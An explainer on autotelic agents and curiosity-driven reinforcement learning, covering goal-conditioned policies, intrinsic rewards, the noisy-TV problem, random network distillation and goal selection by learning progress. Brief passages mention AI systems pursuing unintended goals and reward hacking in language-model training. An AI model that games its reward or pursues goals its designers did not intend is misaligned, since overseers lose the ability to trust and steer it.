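# Learning agents that generate their own goals: curiosity, autotelic agents and open-endedness

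## What it means for an agent to generate its own goals

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and acts on them. People normally define success for an agent in advance by giving it an instruction, a demonstration to copy or a score to raise. A smaller body of research studies agents that are given no task and have to discover what they can do in their surroundings and choose what to attempt. Researchers call an agent *autotelic* when it represents, generates, selects and pursues its own goals and judges for itself whether it has reached them.

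The motive for building such agents is mostly practical. Children learn an enormous range of skills without anyone listing them beforehand, and engineers would like machines that do the same. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes building such agents as a major open challenge in AI, and the experiments have since become more ambitious. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put coding assistants in charge of simulated bodies on an island, told them they were curious, and gave them no task. Over thirty-hour runs, the assistants stacked towers, bowled and laid out patterns on the ground.

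### Reinforcement learning

Most of the agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for improving behaviour through trial and error. Suppose a robot arm stands on a table among a few blocks. The *state* at any moment consists of the angles of the arm's joints, the opening of its gripper and the position of each block. The arm takes an *action*, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left, and the state changes. A *reward function* then assigns a number to what has just happened. If the engineer wants the red block on top of the blue one, the function might return 1 whenever the red block rests there and 0 otherwise. The arm's *policy* is the rule that selects an action for each state. Learning adjusts the policy over many attempts so that actions that tended to lead to reward become more likely.

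The algorithm is designed to maximise a sum of rewards over time, usually written r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A state's *value* is the expected sum starting from that state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that an effective agent chooses by value rather than by immediate reward. For example, if a green block is sitting on the blue one, the arm has to clear it away first, even though doing so brings no immediate reward.

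Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a robot can generate the rewards it learns from. Diagrams of reinforcement learning can mislead readers on this point because they show the reward arriving from outside the agent. The "agent" in the diagram is only the component that learns from reward. The "environment" is everything else, including other parts of the same robot, one of which may compute the reward. The same learning algorithm works whether the reward is based on stacking a block or on the robot's surprise at where a block slid. A reward is *intrinsic* when the system computes it from the agent's own learning or experience, such as surprise or progress, regardless of success at any assigned task.

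### One policy, many goals

If a robot arm has learned only to put a red block on a blue one, an engineer who wants red on green has to write a second reward function and train the arm again. *Goal-conditioned* learning avoids this by giving the policy the goal as an additional input. Instead of π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s, the arm learns π(a | s, g), where g is the goal it is currently pursuing. The same policy can then move the same blocks to different places depending on g.

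Experience with one goal also helps with others. If the arm aims for the left corner and drops the block in the middle of the table, the attempt has failed, but it is still an example of how to put a block in the middle. A technique called hindsight learning trains the agent on this attempt as if the middle had been its goal.

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of what the agent should achieve, often a list of numbers, and R_g is a function that measures how far the agent has achieved it. Suppose the goal is for the red block to be 30 cm along the table and 10 cm in from the edge. Then z_g = (30, 10). One possible R_g gives 1 if the block's centre is within 2 cm of that spot and 0 otherwise. A block at (31, 11) is about 1.4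 cm off and scores 1, while a block at (35, 10) is 5 cm off and scores 0. Another possible R_g gives minus the distance in centimetres, so the same positions score about −1.4 and −5, and the arm gets some credit for moving the block closer.

The policy needs z_g to direct its actions toward the goal, and the learning algorithm needs R_g to determine whether the arm reached it. The set of all goals an agent can represent is its *goal space*. For this arm, the goal space is every pair of coordinates on the table top. The arm cannot set itself the goal of building a tower, because the coordinates don't include height.

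An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has five parts: the states, the actions, the rule by which actions change states, the starting conditions and one reward function. Goal-conditioned learning replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each goal. Engineers usually write these functions and assign the goals; *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that most approaches still work with goals specified beforehand. Colas and colleagues define the problem for autotelic agents without any reward function, so the agent has to supply both the goals and the means of scoring them.

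### Four things that are easy to confuse

The phrase "sets its own goals" covers several quite different machines, and the arm and its blocks can serve to pull them apart.

An agent can work out its own steps towards a goal that somebody else has assigned. *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability by giving a simulated arm target positions for a set of blocks and leaving it to discover how to get them there. One of the 51 targets is a leaning tower. Blocks that jut out will fall unless something holds them, so the arm has to put a spare block underneath as a temporary scaffold, add counterweights, and then take the scaffold away. The task specification lists only the final positions. An agent that discovers it needs a scaffold has in one sense come up with its own goal ("put a block here for now"), but only because the tower requires it.

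The standard terms for this difference are *final goal*, which an agent pursues for its own sake, and *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because it serves another goal. For this arm, the tower is final and the scaffold is instrumental, because the arm would have no reason to build a scaffold if the tower could stand unaided. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's mission and its goals, and points out that different sets of goals can achieve the same mission. A good planner may therefore keep generating new instrumental goals without changing the final goal its designer gave it.

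The arm can instead be rewarded for surprise, with no target. A module predicts where the blocks will end up after each push, and the arm earns a reward when the prediction is wrong. Because falling blocks are hard to predict, the arm may spend hours knocking over stacks. Its policy maps states to actions and takes no goal z_g as input, so nothing in the arm represents knocking over stacks as a goal, even though a visitor might well report that it is trying to do so. Colas and colleagues accordingly class rewards for surprise and novelty among the methods that do not represent goals. In practice, this means that an engineer who later wants the red block at (30, 10) has no input through which to request it.

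An autotelic arm has that input and fills it itself. It picks (30, 10) from its goal space, tries to bring the red block there, applies R_g to the result, learns from the attempt and picks another goal. Work of this kind has been done on real hardware. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended development in animals, humans, and robots* (Baldassarre, Stafford and colleagues, 2014) describes an architecture by Ngo and co-workers for a robot arm in a world of blocks. The architecture generated goals according to its confidence in its predictions of how the blocks would react.

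How much an agent must do for itself to count as autotelic is partly a matter of convention. It could learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which to pick and how to score them. Colas and colleagues require only that the agent pick its own goals, and allow engineers to supply the rest. This low threshold makes the label depend on what one counts as part of the agent. Their example is Agent57, a game-playing algorithm that chooses, at the start of each training episode, how to weigh intrinsic reward against the reward from the game. Its designers presented this choice as a training technique separate from the agent, but if the mechanism that makes it is counted as part of the agent, Agent57 is autotelic.

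Final and instrumental goals are also harder to tell apart in autotelic agents. Such an agent needs a *selection criterion*, a standing measure for preferring some goals to others. Suppose the arm picks (30, 10) because its success rate there has been rising quickly. That goal serves the criterion somewhat as an instrumental goal serves a final one. Yet the arm may not represent the criterion at all, and then it seems odd to call the criterion its final goal. So even when an agent meets the definition of autotelic, it can be unclear whether the goals it generates are new final goals or only new instrumental ones.

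An *open-ended* system keeps producing, over a long time, things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023) write that researchers have not agreed on how open-ended learning differs from autotelic learning. They propose to isolate one elementary property, which is that the process produces, from time to time and over an infinite horizon, elements that an observer considers novel. The arm that picks table-top coordinates lacks this property, because it eventually can put a block anywhere on the table and then produces nothing new, although it still picks every goal itself. If a program instead kept inventing ever stranger structures and assigned them to an arm as goals, the two together could be open-ended, even though the arm chose none of its goals and remained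 an ordinary goal-conditioned learner.

### Where the idea came from

Psychologists debated a version of the means-and-ends question before engineers did. In the 1940s and early 1950s, Clark Hull's influential theory held that animals act to reduce bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and that anything else they find rewarding, including satisfying their curiosity, has become so by association with those needs. Barto recounts evidence that is hard to reconcile with this theory: hungry rats that would rather explore unfamiliar spaces than eat, and monkeys that pressed a bar for a chance to look out of a window. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne argued that exploration appears too soon after birth to derive from hunger or pain, and looked for its sources in novelty, surprise and complexity. In 1959 Robert White grouped exploration and the handling of objects under competence, by which he meant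 effective interaction with the environment.

Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied chess players, rock climbers and surgeons, brought the word *autotelic* into the discussion. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *What's in a game?*, he formed it from the Greek for "self" and "goal" to name activities that people want to do for their own sake, as opposed to "exotelic" ones that they do for a reward. His 1975 book made the experience better known as "flow", and placed it between boredom, when a task is too easy, and anxiety, when it is too hard.

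Computer scientists adopted both ideas. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions, and built a controller that sought out situations where it expected to learn something. Steels (2003) brought the "autotelic principle" from psychology into simulations of agents that develop a language. Each agent monitored its own skill and kept the challenge in balance with it. In *The Architecture of Flow*, Steels wrote that earlier designs lacked an overall motivational mechanism to help the agent decide what to do while pushing it towards greater achievement. Developmental robotics, which builds robots to model how infants learn, then made goal-setting one of its main subjects, and in recent years it has partly merged with reinforcement learning.

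The meaning of "autotelic" has shifted. Csikszentmihalyi applied the word to activities that people enjoy for their own sake, whereas Colas and colleagues apply it to agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. Climbing a route that somebody else chose can be autotelic in the first sense if the climber loves it, and a robot can be autotelic in the second sense even if it chooses a goal only because a formula ranks it highest.

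In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) remark that an agent that decided everything alone, without considering human needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They propose agents that choose their own goals but let a teacher influence their choices.

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe depends on AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. *How to Count AIs* (2026) reports that existing systems already do this. Autotelic agents are systems that people deliberately build to find their own goals.

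## Curiosity as a reward

A reinforcement learner improves by comparing attempts that earned different rewards. If the only reward in a building lies nine rooms away, nearly every early attempt earns 0 and the algorithm has nothing to compare. The usual remedy is an exploration bonus. At each step t the agent receives

rₜ = eₜ + β iₜ,

where eₜ is the reward for the assigned task, iₜ is an intrinsic reward and β sets how much the intrinsic part counts. Without eₜ, curiosity alone drives the agent.

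Researchers have proposed several formulas for the intrinsic reward iₜ. Each is meant to reward the agent for experiences it can learn from, but each fails in a different way.

### Counting visits

The simplest formula bases the bonus on how often the agent has visited a state. If n(s) is the number of visits to state s, the bonus is iₜ = 1/√n(s). The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth, so the agent gets a larger bonus for going where it has rarely been. In environments with few states, mathematicians can prove limits on how far such an agent falls short of the best possible behaviour.

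In large worlds almost no state occurs twice. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen et al., 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose states and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing each number into only ten intervals still produces a table of counts with 10²⁶ entries. Nearly all of them stay at zero, so every state looks equally new.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, get around this with a *pseudo-count*. They train a model that assigns a probability to each screen image in a video game. Let ρ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability after it has trained on that image once more. If the model were a plain tally, with N sightings of the image out of n, then ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving these two equations for N gives

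N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count N̂ is 1.94, as though the agent had seen the image about twice. If it rises only to 0.0201, N̂ is about 196. Similar images share probability, so an image that has never occurred before can still have a high pseudo-count. In a test of this on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew with the real number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time.

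### Prediction error

A second family of formulas rewards surprise. The agent trains a *forward model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states. As the model learns a region, its errors there shrink, and the agent gets more reward elsewhere.

When states are camera images, most of this prediction error can come from irrelevant detail. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict the position of every leaf, so it would keep earning reward for looking at the tree, even though the tree has no effect on it.

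Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts a summary of the image instead of its pixels. One network turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). A second network receives the summaries of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Training on this guess encourages φ to keep whatever the agent's actions change, and gives it no reason to keep the leaves. The forward model then predicts the next summary, and the reward is

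iₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²,

where φ̂ is the predicted summary and η is a scaling factor.

Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, built with the game *Doom*, where the only reward was +1 for finding a vest. When agents started in a room at least 350 steps from the vest, the agent without curiosity and the one that predicted pixels never found it. The agent with the module achieved a perfect score in 66% of runs, or two of the three. In another test, agents started 270 steps away and white noise replaced 40% of the image. The agent with the module still succeeded, while the one that predicted pixels struggled.

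### The noisy-TV problem

The module handles noise well when it is unrelated to the agent's actions, as the white noise in that test was. Randomness that the agent can trigger is harder to filter out. The standard example is a television that shows static, or one that switches to a random channel at each press of a button. The next picture is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can keep watching it indefinitely.

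Suppose an agent can watch three channels and measures its prediction error on a scale from 0 to 1 before and after an hour of viewing.

| Channel | Error before | Error after | Reward for error, at the end | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test card (mastered) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Static (noise) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bouncing ball (learnable) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

An agent that maximises prediction error chooses to watch the static. It would have done so even at the start, when the error was 0.9 for the static and 0.8 for the ball, and the gap widens as the agent learns to predict the ball. If the reward is instead the drop in error, the agent gets nothing for watching the static and 0.3 for watching the ball. Once it can predict the ball well, the error can't fall much further, so the reward approaches zero and the agent has a reason to move on.

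*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the reward, while agents with one usually learned to reach it every time. The study then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after long enough training. Summaries like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did not solve the problem, presumably because a new picture on the screen is strong evidence that the agent has just changed the channel.

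A purely count-based novelty bonus can also keep rewarding an agent for watching static, because every frame is an image the agent has never seen.

### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons a prediction can fail: the model has seen few similar examples, the outcome is random, the model lacks the information or capacity to get it right, or training has failed to find a good fit. Only the first is a sign of novelty. The paper's method tries to isolate it by using a prediction problem with a fixed answer.

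The method uses two neural networks. The *target* network f has random weights that never change, and turns each image x into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The *predictor* network f̂ trains on the images the agent has seen so far, and learns to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the predictor's error:

iₜ = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor copies the target well on images that resemble its training data and badly on others. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

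The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so a coin toss stops producing a bonus once heads and tails are both familiar. With static, the predictor may keep making mistakes because each frame is new, even though the correct answer for each frame is fixed. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration in the presence of noisy televisions as an open problem. The method could also fail if the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly on every possible image, because the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never visited. Ordinary training did not generalise that far in the test with digits.

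### Information gain

One can also measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of its world, each described by parameters θ. The reward for an observation is then

iₜ = D_KL[ p(θ | history and new observation) ‖ p(θ | history) ],

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new set of probabilities has moved from the old one. Say the agent gives equal odds to two hypotheses: a lever opens the left door, or it opens the right door. It pulls the lever and the left door opens. Its belief moves from 50–50 to certainty, a gain of exactly one bit. A second pull gains nothing. Static gains nothing either, since both hypotheses predict it equally badly and their odds stay where they were.

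For a neural network, updating the probabilities of all possible weights exactly is generally intractable. Houthooft and colleagues approximate the update by giving each weight a mean and a spread, and measure information gain by how far these shift when the network trains on a new observation. They tried this on simulated control problems with rare rewards, such as a car that earns +1 only when it escapes from a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goals, while agents rewarded for approximate information gain did significantly better. In the *Doom* maze, the information-gain agent reached an average score of 46% from the 270-step start, against 100% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, though the two agents also used different learning algorithms.

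Even an agent rewarded with the exact information gain might stop exploring too soon. Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for the kind of model they study, information gain is never more than 1/N̂. After a hundred visits it is therefore at most 0.01, while the 1/√n bonus is still 0.1. By an earlier theorem, no bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/n can guarantee near-optimal exploration.

### Learning progress

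The last column of the television table is *learning progress*. If eₙ is the agent's error on some activity and eₙ₊₁ is its error after one more piece of experience, the reward is

i = eₙ − eₙ₊₁.

Schmidhuber (2008) recounts in *Driven by Compression Progress* that his first curious system, from 1990, earned reward in proportion to its prediction errors, on the assumption that a predictor will improve wherever its error is high. That assumption fails when the error comes from noise or when the predictor is too weak to learn the pattern. His 1991 system therefore earned reward for improvement in its predictions.

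Progress is much harder to measure than error, because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the agent's measured error on the static is 0.93 one minute and 0.87 the next by chance, it records progress of 0.06 where there was none. This false progress outweighs a slow but real improvement of 0.01 on another channel. The agent also has to keep a record of how well it used to predict. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way of measuring learning progress, and used prediction error instead.

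Learning progress can now be estimated with less computation. γ-Progress keeps a second copy of the model that changes more slowly. At each update, the copy keeps 99% of its old weights and takes 1% from the current model. The reward is how much worse the copy predicts than the current model. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses this method in a simulated zebrafish, and also tests a reward for disagreement among three separately initialised models. Models that have seen enough static should settle on the same average guess, so static should stop producing disagreement. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes another method, which rewards a model's improvement directly.

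Learning progress is a better definition of curiosity than prediction error, but rewarding it does not always produce a better agent. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) discusses WorldLLM, a system in which a language model writes and revises hypotheses about its surroundings. Prediction error worked best there, and learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. The textbook weakness of prediction error is that it rewards an agent for watching unpredictable noise, such as static on a television, and this matters little in an environment without such noise.

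### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's most general version measures learning in bits. The agent stores its whole history h of actions and observations, and maintains a program p that compresses it. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits the compressed history takes up. When the agent improves its program from p_old to p_new, it earns

i = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h).

If the history took 1,000 bits and the agent finds a pattern that brings it down to 700, the reward is 300. The two programs have to compress the same history. If each were scored on the data available at its own time, the agent could lower its average number of bits per observation without learning anything, by sitting in a dark room where each new observation takes almost no bits to store. Under Schmidhuber's formula, neither the dark room nor the white noise earns a reward, because the agent can't improve its compression of either.

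Compression progress is close to learning progress measured over the agent's whole life, because a good predictor compresses a history by storing only its errors. It is also close to information gain. Houthooft and colleagues show that, if their approximation were perfect, compression progress would be the same divergence as information gain with the old and new beliefs swapped. They found no significant difference between the two in their experiments.

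Schmidhuber applies the idea beyond robots. He argues that an observer finds a thing beautiful when it takes few bits to describe, and interesting while the observer is still learning to describe it in fewer bits. In his view, scientists, composers and comedians all produce data with a regularity that their audience has not yet noticed. His evidence for these claims is largely anecdotal, including seeing himself grin in the mirror as he learned to juggle, and he proposes psychological experiments to test them.

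Compression progress is hard to implement. There is no general way to find the shortest program that produces a given history, so the reward depends on which patterns a particular compressor can detect. A short program can generate all the digits of π, but they look random to a compressor that relies on simple statistics, and an agent with that compressor would get no more reward from them than from static. Comparing two compressors on an entire history is also slow, so the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, which makes it hard for the learning algorithm to connect them.

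### Games without a score

In a large-scale study, Burda and colleagues trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games. The agents saw neither the score nor any signal that a game had ended. The researchers used the score only afterwards, to see how well the agents had played.

The agents outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games when they used features learned as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and in 70% when they used features from a fixed random network. Beating random play is a weak test, and in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than that. Some individual results are more impressive. In *Super Mario Bros.*, Pathak and colleagues' earlier agent had crossed a little over 30% of the first level before reaching a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to jump. The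 new agent, with far more training and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, discovered 11 levels. When curious agents played both sides of two-player *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

An agent can score points without seeing the score because of how people design games. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks earns points and also leaves a more complicated wall, which is harder to predict. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent has seen many times, so it finds the most surprise by staying alive and hitting bricks. Burda and colleagues suggest that designers lay out games to lead a curious player onward, so novelty and score tend to coincide. The result therefore depends as much on the design of the games as on curiosity, and gives little reason to expect the same match in environments that nobody designed to be explored.

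*Montezuma's Revenge* was the hardest test. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and even under the best play the rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. Most agents before 2016 scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' pseudo-counts took an agent through 15 rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points. With random network distillation and no access to the score, the agents of Burda and colleagues consistently found more than half of the rooms. The researchers then combined the bonus with the score and trained on nearly two billion frames of each of six difficult games. These were the average final scores:

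| Game | Random network distillation | No bonus | Error in predicting the next state | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In the same experiments, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting what would happen next scored 400 points. It suffered from the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent keeps earning reward from randomness it can't learn to predict. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so an agent on the boundary between two rooms could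 not know whether its next step would carry it across. The agent ended up moving back and forth between the same two rooms.

The lower half of the table shows how far the bonus falls short elsewhere. One reason, according to the researchers, is that it handles *local* exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans whose rewards come much later. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to keep two of the four keys for the last two doors, and so pass up nearer doors that would give a reward at once. The agent rarely stumbled on this strategy. Once it had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it would also jump back and forth over a moving skull or step between laser gates, perhaps because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so remained rare in its experience.

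### Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

Since 2025 the same idea has returned in the training of language models, as a bonus for unusual answers. Developers improve a model's reasoning by rewarding correct answers to problems whose solutions a program can check. A common algorithm, GRPO, compares a group of answers to the same question, so the model learns almost nothing when all of them are right or all are wrong. The answers also tend to grow more alike as training goes on, which the bonus is meant to counter.

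*CDE* (2025) takes the bonus from the model's own probabilities. If an answer o consists of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | question and earlier tokens).

An answer gets a bonus of about 0.1 if each of its tokens had a probability of 0.9, and about 1.2 if each had a probability of 0.3. Gibberish poses the same problem as the noisy television, because it is always improbable. *CDE* therefore caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the size of the ordinary reward. If a wrong answer earns an ordinary reward of 0, the cap is also 0, so an improbable wrong answer gets no bonus. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards improbable reasoning steps, but subtracts a penalty so that a few very rare tokens cannot dominate the total.

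*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards correct solutions that differ from one another, and also restarts the model from promising points partway through an answer. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, by about 5 percentage points over GRPO, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts by about 7 points. Because the method has two parts, these gains can't be attributed to the novelty reward alone.

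A model trained with a novelty bonus can get worse at other things. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) addresses this problem by training two models, an explorer and a student. The explorer receives the novelty bonus, and a filter discards its failed attempts. The student learns from the remaining attempts, then continues training with a reward for correctness alone. The student's answers became more accurate and more varied, and it did not decline as the explorer did.

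The bonuses help, at least for models of roughly 1.7 to 4 billion parameters working on mathematics. Each method also limits the bonus with a cap, a penalty, a test of correctness or a second model. For tasks where no program can check the answer, *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open how to encourage exploration without also encouraging *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score in ways its designers did not intend.

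These bonuses also measure something different from their predecessors in games. As Amayuelas and colleagues point out, *CDE* and similar methods score the model's own output, whereas a forward model's error depends on how the world responded. A language model can earn the bonus by phrasing a proof unusually, and learn nothing about any environment. (Whether language-model agents deserve to be called curious at all is a question for a later section.)

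In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) reward language-model agents for exploring their surroundings. For each simulated household, science laboratory or crafting game, they fix a list of things worth discovering, such as locations, objects and ways of using them. The reward is the fraction of the list that the agent finds. Agents trained only on tasks explored narrowly and repeated themselves. Alternating task training with exploration training made them find more and do better on tasks afterwards. However, the method requires a list made beforehand. It avoids the noisy television problem because static isn't on the list, but the reward no longer comes from what the agent has learned.

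### Experiences without goals

Colas and colleagues divide intrinsic rewards into *knowledge-based* ones, which concern prediction, and *competence-based* ones, which concern control. The classic formulas, from counting to compression progress, are knowledge-based. Agents trained on these rewards, like the robot arm that was rewarded for surprise and knocked over stacks of blocks, do not represent goals.

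Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent learned to kill and dodge enemies without any direct reward for doing so or for staying alive. Dying sent it back to scenery it could already predict, so it earned more curiosity reward by surviving.

Without goals, an agent can lose the skills it learned from curiosity, because the curiosity reward fades as it learns. When Pathak and colleagues moved their agent from the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* to the third, it covered an average distance of 319 units with no further training. After it continued learning from curiosity in the new level, the average dropped to 98. The agent had reached a point it could not pass, and everything before that point had become predictable. The reward fell almost to zero, so nothing reinforced the agent's behaviour and its policy degenerated. The *Montezuma's Revenge* agents that played without a score had a milder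 form of this problem. They learned to use objects that opened the way to new rooms, but had no incentive to keep doing so once it became repetitive, so their scores rose and fell.

An agent that represented "fetch the key" as a goal could practise it repeatedly and measure its improvement. Such an agent can measure learning progress by the rise in its success rate at a goal instead of the fall in its prediction error, and use that measure to choose which goal to practise next.

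## Agents that choose which goals to practise

Autotelic agents learn by repeating a loop that researchers call *intrinsically motivated goal exploration*. The method began in robotics, where each attempt takes seconds of real time, so a robot doesn't have time for thousands of attempts at goals it has already mastered or will never reach.

### The loop, step by step

The robot arm with the red block illustrates the loop that Colas and colleagues describe for reinforcement learning. As before, the arm's goals are positions on the table top, and an attempt scores 1 if it ends within 2 cm of the target and 0 otherwise.

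1. The arm observes where everything is and picks a goal from its goal space, say (30, 10).
2. It acts. The policy moves the arm for a fixed number of steps. The block stops at (22, 14), about 9 cm from the target.
3. It stores every state and action from the attempt in a memory, together with the goal.
4. It draws a batch of attempts from the memory and relabels some of them. In a second copy of this attempt, it replaces the goal (30, 10) with (22, 14), the position that the block reached by accident.
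5. It computes its own reward for each copy. The original earns 0 and the relabelled copy earns 1.
6. It updates the policy. The relabelled copy makes the same movements more likely the next time the goal is (22, 14). It also has some effect on nearby goals, because a neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs.
7. It updates its goal space, if it learns one. An arm that works from camera images might revise its summary of what the table can look like. An arm with a goal space fixed by an engineer skips this step.
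8. It updates the way it chooses goals. If it now succeeds around (30, 10) more often than it used to, it may practise there more.

The fourth step, *hindsight relabelling*, matters most early in training, when nearly every attempt fails and the original copies receive only zero rewards. It depends on the arm having its own reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives a reward for what it did and can't calculate what the reward would have been under a different goal.

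Relabelling can't help much if the arm never touches the block, because the relabelled attempts then only train it to leave the block where it is. The arm also needs a good way to choose goals.

### Choosing a goal by progress

Many autotelic agents choose goals by learning progress, measured as the change in their success rate. Suppose the arm has three goals and compares its recent success rate on each with an earlier one. It makes one choice in five at random and the rest in proportion to progress. With n goals, the probability of picking goal g is

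P(g) = 0.2/n + 0.8 × LP(g) / (sum of LP over all goals),

where LP(g) is the progress on g.

| Goal for the red block | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near corner | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 10.5% |
| Far corner | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 82.9% |
| Behind the blue block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.7% |

The arm spends most of its time on the far corner, where it is improving with practice. It has little left to learn about reaching the near corner. The third goal gets only its share of the random choices, since the arm can't distinguish an impossible goal from one that is too hard for now.

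Those random choices let the arm find out. Suppose it gets good at the far corner, and its success rate there now rises only from 0.90 to 0.91. Along the way it has learned to steer the block around obstacles, so its success rate behind the blue block goes from 0 to 0.15. If the near corner stays at 0.96, the probability of choosing each goal becomes 6.7% for the near corner, 11.7% for the far corner and 81.7% for behind the blue block. The arm moves on to the harder goal without anyone ranking the three by difficulty.

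Most systems use the absolute value of the change in success rate, so the agent also practises goals it is getting worse at. If the arm's success rate at reaching the near corner fell from 0.96 to 0.70, its absolute progress there would be 0.26, and it would practise reaching that corner again to relearn the skill.

Colas and colleagues point out that a simpler rule, practising goals that the agent reaches about half the time, fails when the outcome is partly random. If a gust of air knocks the block off its target in half the attempts, the success rate stays at 0.5 and the arm keeps practising something it can't improve. This is the noisy-television problem again, and learning progress avoids it in the same way.

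### From a robot dog to a fifteen-jointed arm

Robots used learning progress to choose movements before they used it to choose goals. In the Playground Experiment, published in 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner put a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys that it could bite or bash. The dog predicted the results of its movements and favoured the kinds of movement for which its predictions were improving fastest. Its behaviour went through stages, from undirected movements to biting the toy that could be bitten and bashing the one that would swing.

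The dog chose which movements to try. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013) argue in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* that this becomes inefficient for robots with many joints, because they can produce the same result in many ways. Such a robot may learn ten ways to push a ball forward when it would be more useful to learn to push it in ten directions. Their system, SAGG-RIAC, therefore picks a result first and then looks for a movement that produces it.

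SAGG-RIAC divides the goal space into regions and measures progress in each. For an arm reaching towards a point, competence is the negative of the final distance to the goal divided by the starting distance. It runs from −1, for no improvement, to 0, for a perfect reach. The system takes the most recent goals in a region and adds up the competence scores for the older half and the newer half. The region's interest is the absolute difference between the two sums, divided by the number of goals. If the older five of ten attempts averaged −0.8 and the newer five −0.4, the interest is |−4 − (−2)| / 10 = 0.2. When a region has accumulated enough goals, the system splits it in two, choosing the split that best separates high interest from low.

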